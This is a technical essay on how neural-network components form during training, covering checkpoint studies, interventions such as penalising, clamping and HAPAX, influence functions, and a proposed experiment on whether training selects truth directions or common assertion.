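Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist who studies how networks develop, objects to explaining networks only by their finished state. She called this habit "interpretability creationism" in a 2023 article of the same name in The Gradient, and compared it to folk tales such as how the leopard got its spots, which give a trait a pleasing purpose without any knowledge of evolution. In *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she told Quanta Magazine that without knowing a model's origins "you don't understand why anything works".

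Saphra's fuller argument, in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, uses the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird whose eggs have markings unique to each mother. By her account, European scientists first assumed that the markings were camouflage. The better explanation is that they help the bird tell its own eggs from those that cuckoo finches lay in its nest. Birds that spread to islands without such parasites gradually lose the markings on their eggs.

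She describes several ways a researcher could misread a finished network. A structure may be a side effect of training that the network never needed. It may be a leftover so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still does damage. Or it may have been a necessary step towards something else, but look unimportant now because removing it does no harm. An entangled leftover could pass a careless test of whether the network uses it, which is one reason Harding's control condition matters.

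A present-moment test can also expose some just-so stories. If someone put foreign eggs in a prinia's nest and the bird threw out only those with different markings, we would know that it uses markings to recognise eggs, but not yet why prinia eggs have them. In The Gradient, Saphra accepts that researchers can make simple claims from a finished model alone, for example that certain neurons are active when a certain property is present.

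Biderman, Saphra and colleagues make a broader case for studying training. They describe a model as a snapshot of a changing process, and they think a science of AI should ask why a model developed a behaviour as well as why it gave a certain output. Such a science would let developers predict a model's properties before training ends, correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want.

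These are strong reasons to study history, but someone who defines representation by present-moment tests can accept all of them.

### Appearing as the loss falls

A story about training can also be a just-so story. The loss falls during most of a training run, so almost any feature that forms will form while the loss is falling. If a truth direction appears during that time, the timing alone doesn't show that training selected it because it lowered the loss.

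Coincidences in timing are especially easy to find in the Pythia models, so two things that both appear around step 1,000 may be otherwise unrelated. Most of the features that Ge and colleagues followed began to form around that step, and Yin and Steinhardt date induction heads to the same time. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, reports that models also begin to distinguish the "lamb" in "marinated lamb" from the "lamb" in "friendly lamb" around then.

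Some of the largest falls in loss happen before most features form. Ge and colleagues found that early in training, a model mainly learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. A useful feature may also form without visibly changing the loss. Registering truth lowers the loss on the second claim by about 0.08 bits when 99% of texts are truthful. If only one token in a thousand benefited this much, the average loss would fall by 0.00008 bits. Biderman and colleagues mention a finding by Kangaslahti and colleagues that smooth loss curves can hide sudden improvements in particular skills, which show up only when researchers separate the loss by type of example.

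In the toy world, a truth direction formed even though tracking truth brought no benefit. In the simplest version, Ravfogel and colleagues fixed how the network combines earlier tokens and made every training text truthful, so the benefit from registering which texts are true was H(1) = 0. The network still separated true claims from false ones when they tested it on both.

The reason is in how the layer stores facts. For a subject x and a claimed answer y, it adds together two learned vectors. With every coefficient set to 1 for simplicity, they are

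subject: −e(x) + u(correct answer for x)

answer: e(subject that y is correct for) − u(y)

Each e and u is a separate direction of length 1. If y is the correct answer, the terms cancel and the sum is zero. Otherwise four terms remain and the sum has squared length 4. The layer halves this sum and adds two more vectors of length 1, one for the answer and one for its position in the text. The result has squared length 2 for a true claim and 3 for a false one. The network then rescales the result to length 1, which leaves the position part at 1/√2 = 0.71 for a true claim and 1/√3 = 0.58 for a false one, so a probe can read the truth of the claim from the size of the position part.

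The cancellation helped the network predict truthful texts more confidently. But no training text was false, so no update could have favoured the difference between 0.71 and 0.58. On the counterfactual reading of "selected for", that difference is a by-product, although someone watching the checkpoints would presumably have seen it form as the loss fell.

When Ravfogel and colleagues also let training change how the network combined the tokens, the separation didn't form if every text was true, but it did form if one text in a thousand was false. False texts therefore seem to have been necessary in that less artificial network. Comparing runs with different data gives much better evidence of selection than knowing when the separation formed.

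Saphra describes another case in which timing suggested a causal link but didn't establish it. In BERT, some attention heads link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. This pattern appeared suddenly about 20,000 steps into training, together with a sharp drop in the loss, and the model's scores on grammar tests rose soon afterwards. But across 25 finished models, the strength of the pattern did not correlate significantly with loss or grammar scores. Saphra and her colleagues had to intervene in training to find out whether the model's grammatical ability depended on the pattern.

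Disabling parts of a model at saved checkpoints gives better evidence than timing alone, and it requires no retraining. Trott and a colleague found attention heads that began to link "lamb" to "marinated" just as a small model began to distinguish the meanings of "lamb". They then disabled these heads at every checkpoint, which did no harm before the model had this ability but reduced performance later. The result shows when the heads became useful, but not which information mattered, because disabling a whole head removes everything it carries.

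Wang and colleagues measure something closer to selection. At each of 19 checkpoints, they calculate how the loss would change if the activations moved slightly in each direction. They then calculate what share of this sensitivity lies along the directions that a probe uses for a concept, such as parts of speech. If a probe uses 10 directions out of 1,000, we would expect 1% of the sensitivity to lie along them by chance. A share of 4% is four times as much, so it scores log₂ 4 = 2. The concept's "energy" is this score minus the score of a probe trained on random labels. If that second probe scores 1, the energy is 2 − 1 = 1.

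For 11 of 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of 12 in Pythia-1B, the first clear peak in energy came before the steepest rise in the probe's score. For some concepts, energy peaked early and then declined but stayed above zero, while for others it rose again late in training. Wang and colleagues suggest that some concepts may need continual reinforcement. If so, a single date of origin would leave out much of their history.

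The toy network with two weights shows what this measure leaves out. The update to the producer's weight is

u_new = u − η · (∂L/∂a) · s

where ∂L/∂a is the sensitivity of the loss to the activation a, and s is the signal about truth. The energy measure uses the square of the sensitivity and ignores s. If the sensitivity were large but unrelated to s, the updates would tend to cancel out and the producer wouldn't grow, yet the energy could be high. High energy therefore shows that a direction mattered to the loss at that moment, which selection requires, but not that the updates favoured what the direction carried.

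### When a developer releases no checkpoints

All of these methods need weights saved during training. Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, but followed training only in the Pythia models. With only the finished Llama 2, a researcher can measure what a head does now but can't see whether it used to be an induction head.

If a model's own checkpoints are unavailable, one substitute is to train a similar model and save its checkpoints. This can show what kind of mechanism such training tends to produce, but it is a poor guide to the history of a particular component because the details vary from run to run. Biderman and colleagues cite a study by Rivière and Trott in which the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing word meanings appeared in different layers depending on the random starting weights. Smaller models are also imperfect substitutes. In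 one study, a large model's own partly trained checkpoints were better than fully trained smaller models at predicting which texts the large model would memorise.

Even released checkpoints leave gaps. The Pythia-6.9B table goes from step 1,000 to step 3,000, and the truth signal could have formed anywhere in between. Ge and colleagues note that a crosscoder needs more memory and computation for each added checkpoint, so they used 32 of the 154.

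When a developer releases both the pre-trained and fine-tuned versions of a model, researchers can compare them as two checkpoints to see whether fine-tuning changed the truth direction or how later layers use it. Researchers can't tell from these two checkpoints when the direction formed during pre-training, or whether it began as a by-product that the network only later came to use.

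## Experiments that alter training to find what was selected

Even a complete set of checkpoints shows only what happened in one training run. To find out whether training built a component because of what the component did, a researcher has to train again with something changed. Researchers have suppressed the component, fixed the parts around it, or removed the benefit it brought. Under the counterfactual reading of "selected for", the relevant test is to remove the benefit and check whether training still builds and keeps the component.

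### Penalising a structure

To fill the gap in "builds ugly ___", one of BERT's attention heads might attend to the adjective and another to the verb. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, call this grammatical specialisation syntactic attention structure. To test whether BERT's grammar scores depended on it, they trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

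L = L_BERT + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

L_BERT is the usual loss. The sum covers every pair of grammatically linked words, and γ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three random seeds after 100,000 steps. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model scores the grammatical sentence higher, so 0.5 is chance.

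| Treatment of the structure | Loss | Grammar score | Score on other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. This conclusion is a little strong for a fall from 0.74 to 0.67, and they add that the penalised model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it lost.

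The penalty may also remove information about meaning. "Builds" and "ugly" help a model predict "nests" partly through their meaning, and a model that can't attend to them loses that help. Penalising attention to equally informative words that have no grammatical link would help to separate this effect from the loss of grammatical information.

Even a perfect version of this experiment wouldn't test the counterfactual reading, because it suppresses the structure and measures the effect on grammar. Plucking a bird likewise stops it flying without showing that feathers first evolved for flight. Testing the counterfactual reading would mean finding out whether the structure still forms when it doesn't help with grammar.

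### Clamping parts of a circuit

An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and together they form an induction circuit. In the text "Juana Torres", the previous-token head records at "Torres" that the token before it was "Juana". When "Juana" appears again, the induction head uses that record to predict "Torres".

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studies this circuit in two-layer transformers. Each input showed two handwritten characters with labels, then repeated one character and asked for its label. The labels changed from one input to the next, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising them. For a long time it guessed between the two labels shown, and then its accuracy rose quickly from 50% to 99.99%.

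Removing the strongest of the eight second-layer heads from the finished network lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other head had almost no effect. Singh and colleagues also trained networks with only one second-layer head active from the start. Whichever head they chose, the network learned the task, though more slowly. So if "selected for" meant that the network would have failed without a head, training would have selected none of these heads for anything. This real case of the substitution problem is a good reason to look at the updates to a head in the actual run.

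They also "clamped" parts of the circuit, fixing them at their ideal behaviour throughout training. With the whole first layer clamped, the rapid improvement took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. With everything clamped except the copying of the label to the output, the loss fell smoothly from the start. Singh and colleagues concluded that the sudden improvement probably comes from three parts that have to develop together: the previous-token head, the matching of the two characters, and the copying of the label.

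The toy network with two weights shows why clamping speeds up learning. With u and v both at 0.1, the first update raised u to about 0.105. If a researcher clamps v at 1, the same example raises u to about 0.148, because v multiplies the update to u.

Clamping therefore shows which parts must form before the others can. It doesn't show what training selected any part for, because it supplies a working component without removing the training pressure to form one. Singh and colleagues came closer to answering that question by varying the data. Adding characters slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while adding labels did the reverse. This ties each part to one aspect of the task, though a part can become harder to learn without becoming more or less useful.

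### Taking away the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with a billion weights on ordinary text, but left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted. If "Juana Torres" had already appeared, the model still received the second "Torres" as input, but predicting it did not lower the loss. This method, which they call HAPAX, excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

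In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 80% on a measure of how well they find the earlier match, compared with only one in the HAPAX model. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated sequence of random tokens with 93.7% accuracy, and the HAPAX model with 13.3%. Şahin and colleagues also trained a model while ignoring the same number of tokens chosen at random, and it scored 93.5%, so having less to learn from doesn't by itself explain the HAPAX model's low score.

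This is much closer to the counterfactual reading, since the benefit disappeared and the components mostly failed to form. However, HAPAX also penalizes copying. If the text continues "Juana said", the word "said" still counts toward the loss, so a head that promotes "Torres" there can only raise it. Of the ten HAPAX heads that were best at finding the match, six made the matching token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. The updates may have worked against induction heads rather than merely failing to favor them. A cleaner version would also exclude from the loss the tokens where copying gives the wrong answer.

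Some matching doesn't come from selection, because some heads have a slight tendency to match before any update has favoured it. Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of an early layer from a partly trained model into the same model with its random starting weights. The best matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that improved most were also among the best matchers at the end of ordinary training.

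In the Pythia models, function-vector heads often start out as induction heads. They still developed under HAPAX, so a strong induction stage doesn't seem to be necessary for them.

Other researchers have controlled such components through the training data. Şahin and colleagues describe work by Wang and Murfet, who could speed up, delay or prevent induction in a model with 3 million weights by changing how much each token counted during training. Data can also affect whether an ability lasts. In small transformers, the ability to learn from examples in the input can fade as another strategy takes over. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that this ability persisted when the examples in the input matched the query. Such evidence about what training keeps matters if only recent selection determines function.

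Interventions during training can give different results from tests on the finished network. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied a model that had learned a behaviour from texts warning against it. Switching off four related features while the model wrote left the behaviour at 88%, but fine-tuning the model with those features held at zero reduced it to 0%. The present-moment test alone would have suggested that the model didn't need these features. But fine-tuning changes many weights, so the result doesn't show that the original training selected the features for this behaviour.

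### Tracing a component to its training examples

Retraining a network without each of its examples in turn would be impossibly slow. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained network. If m is some measurement of the network, such as its loss on a test question, then giving a training example z slightly more weight changes m in proportion to

I(z) = −∇m(w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the rate at which the loss on the example changes with each weight, and ∇m(w) is the same rate for the measurement. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the total loss curves. If a network has one weight, and ∇L(z) is 0.2, H is 4 and ∇m(w) is −0.5, then the influence is 0.025, so counting the example 1% more would raise the measurement by about 0.00025.

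For a model with 14 million weights, H has almost 200 trillion entries, so researchers approximate it one layer at a time. The theory assumes that training has settled on a single best set of weights and that the order of the training examples doesn't matter. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that neural networks break these assumptions. Researchers therefore need to check influence scores against the results of actually retraining the model.

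*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) reports experiments that altered the training of Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights to study induction heads. It scored training examples by their influence on how well a head did its job, considering only that head's own weights. Ignoring the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later, and repeating them made the heads form earlier. Doing the same with random examples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength in every case, so the influential examples affected when the heads formed more than whether they did.

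Many of the most influential examples were repetitive, such as web markup or the string "Aczg" repeated many times. This suggests that training built the heads to handle repetition, but these texts also differ from ordinary prose in other ways. Chen, Luo and Pan then had a language model find patterns in the examples and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the head scores by 10% to 16%. This result is better evidence of which property mattered, because the new text shares the patterns but not the original content.

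Most examples would not help with the truth direction, because they are both true and commonly asserted. Articles debunking the Einstein story would be more informative. If they strengthened the direction while anecdotes repeating the story weakened it, that would be some evidence that training selected the direction for tracking truth rather than common assertion.

### Influence at different stages

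The same example can help learning at one stage of training and hinder it at another. Lee and colleagues trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. At first, the dog example helped the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, the dog example made learning about sparrows harder.

To follow such changes, they used a version of influence that doesn't require H. It considers many slightly different versions of the network at a checkpoint and calculates

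I(z) = −Cov(L(z), m)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the measurement tends to rise and fall with the loss on the example. Lee and colleagues then retrained the network, leaving out an example for only a short part of training. The loss changed most when they left it out at the stage where its estimated influence was greatest.

A component's effect can also change direction during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed a fixed set of copying heads in a model with 160 million weights. The heads at first made the model's answers worse, but later became useful. In a separately trained model of the same size, the heads later followed a different course. A single influence score for all of training would hide such changes, and a score from another run might reflect a different history.

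Unrolled differentiation traces a training example's effect through every update. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that the method doesn't require the network to have finished learning and can account for the order of the examples. This suits the counterfactual reading, which concerns the updates in one actual run. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead aim to predict how data changes the range of models that training might produce. Their approach could show what a kind of training tends to select, even if a particular network turned out differently.

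Fine-tuning is harder to trace when a model learns from its own answers. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested attribution under this kind of training and found that it could identify the steps that had trained the model, but not the answers that carried the behaviour. Among those steps, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. This makes it harder to use attribution to show that rewards for truthful answers gave a direction its function.

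### An experiment on truth and common assertion

The closest existing experiment concerns outputs, not internal states. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ)]

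The sum includes every error that could have appeared, so a model that only matched the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. A model with 86 million weights scored 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed one consistent false rule. Most of the shortfall came from the wrong solutions being shorter. When consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions by 60 to 40, the model preferred the error in 72% of comparisons, and at 80 to 20, in 90%.

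Popular errors are more like the consistent rule, because people who are wrong about Einstein mostly repeat the same error. But consistency doesn't always cancel the preference for correct answers. When a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, the correct share was still 55.6%, and Krestnikov has not established why.

A similar experiment could test what training selects a truth direction for. Suppose each training text is about a town beside a river. It begins with a traveller's journal, which records enough bridge crossings to work out which bank the town is on. Several villagers then say which bank they think it is. The text ends with a claim, such as "Arlo is on the north bank", and one of two invented words, "mip" or "dob". Only the invented word counts towards the loss.

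In the truth runs, "mip" follows true claims, while in the assertion runs it follows claims that most villagers make. In both, "dob" follows the remaining claims. Everything else is the same, including the starting weights and the order of the texts. If the villagers are always right, the two kinds of run produce identical networks. To separate truth from common assertion, the researcher then makes most villagers wrong in a fraction d of the texts.

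In a truth run, a network that relies only on the villagers has an average loss of at least H(d) bits, where H is the formula for the benefit of tracking truth in the toy world of two-claim texts. A network that works out the truth from the journal can bring its loss close to zero.

| Share of texts where most villagers are wrong | Such texts in a million | Minimum loss from relying on villagers, in bits |
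|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.469 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 1 |

For each trained network, the researcher would calculate a truth direction from texts where the villagers are right, as Marks and Tegmark did with simple facts, and then apply it to texts where they are wrong. The results would show how many exceptions training must include before the direction follows truth in one kind of run and common assertion in the other.

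To apply the counterfactual reading directly, a researcher could also continue training from the same checkpoint twice, once with the usual texts and once with the bridge crossings deleted from the journals. If the updates maintain the direction less strongly without the crossings, training was keeping the direction at least partly for the information the crossings provide. Deleting the villagers' statements would test for common assertion in the same way. Deletion is better than swapping journals between texts, because swapped journals would penalize the network for using them, much as HAPAX penalized copying.

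Training on real text rewards a mixture of truth and common assertion, so further runs could include some disputed texts that state the truth and others that repeat what the villagers say. Krestnikov's results suggest that a network would usually learn the more frequent pattern. If each text also named its publisher, and some publishers were more reliable than others, training would reward a network for tracking both truth and common assertion.

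Researchers could also use these networks to measure the error rates of present-moment tests, which they can't do with random networks. A second researcher, who doesn't know how each network was trained, would run the tests and decide whether that network's direction represents truth or common assertion. The number of wrong answers for each kind of training would show how far to trust the tests.

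The experiment wouldn't separate truth from everything that coincides with it. The journals are always right, so a direction that follows "what the journal implies" would look the same as one that follows truth. Adding a few unreliable journals, along with some other evidence of where the town is, would separate the two, but truth would then coincide with whatever the remaining evidence implies. An experiment of this kind can only decide between properties that the researcher has thought to separate.

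### Cost and scale

With five values of d and three random seeds, the basic experiment needs 27 runs rather than 30, because the two kinds of run coincide when d is zero. That is practical for small networks. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per weight per token. Şahin and colleagues' main model, with a billion weights and 41.7 billion tokens, would therefore need about 2.5 × 10²⁰ calculations per run. A model with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens would need over 3,000 times as many.

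The computation that retraining requires already limits the evidence. Chen, Luo and Pan calculated influence scores for models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights but didn't retrain them. Şahin and colleagues ran their random control for only 5,000 steps, compared with 19,900 for the main run, and their main results come from one seed, with two supplementary runs. *GUDA* (2026) describes a method for image generators that needs less computation. The method makes a trained model unlearn a whole group of examples, to approximate a model that never trained on them. But for the truth direction, researchers would still have to check the approximation by retraining.

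Some findings carry over from small models to larger ones. The patterns that Chen, Luo and Pan found with their 14-million-weight model also strengthened induction heads in the 160-million-weight model, and by more than patterns found with the larger model itself. Other results change with size. On Krestnikov's main data, the preference for correct solutions over random errors appeared only at 86 million weights, although the measure is biased downwards in smaller models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that larger models need fewer steps on average before a new ability emerges. So a small network that never separates truth from common assertion might just need more training, and a large one might have room for a separate direction for each.

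A developer could still use the deletion test on a large model by resuming training from a saved checkpoint for a few hundred steps. This experiment would show what the late updates were maintaining, but not why the direction first formed.
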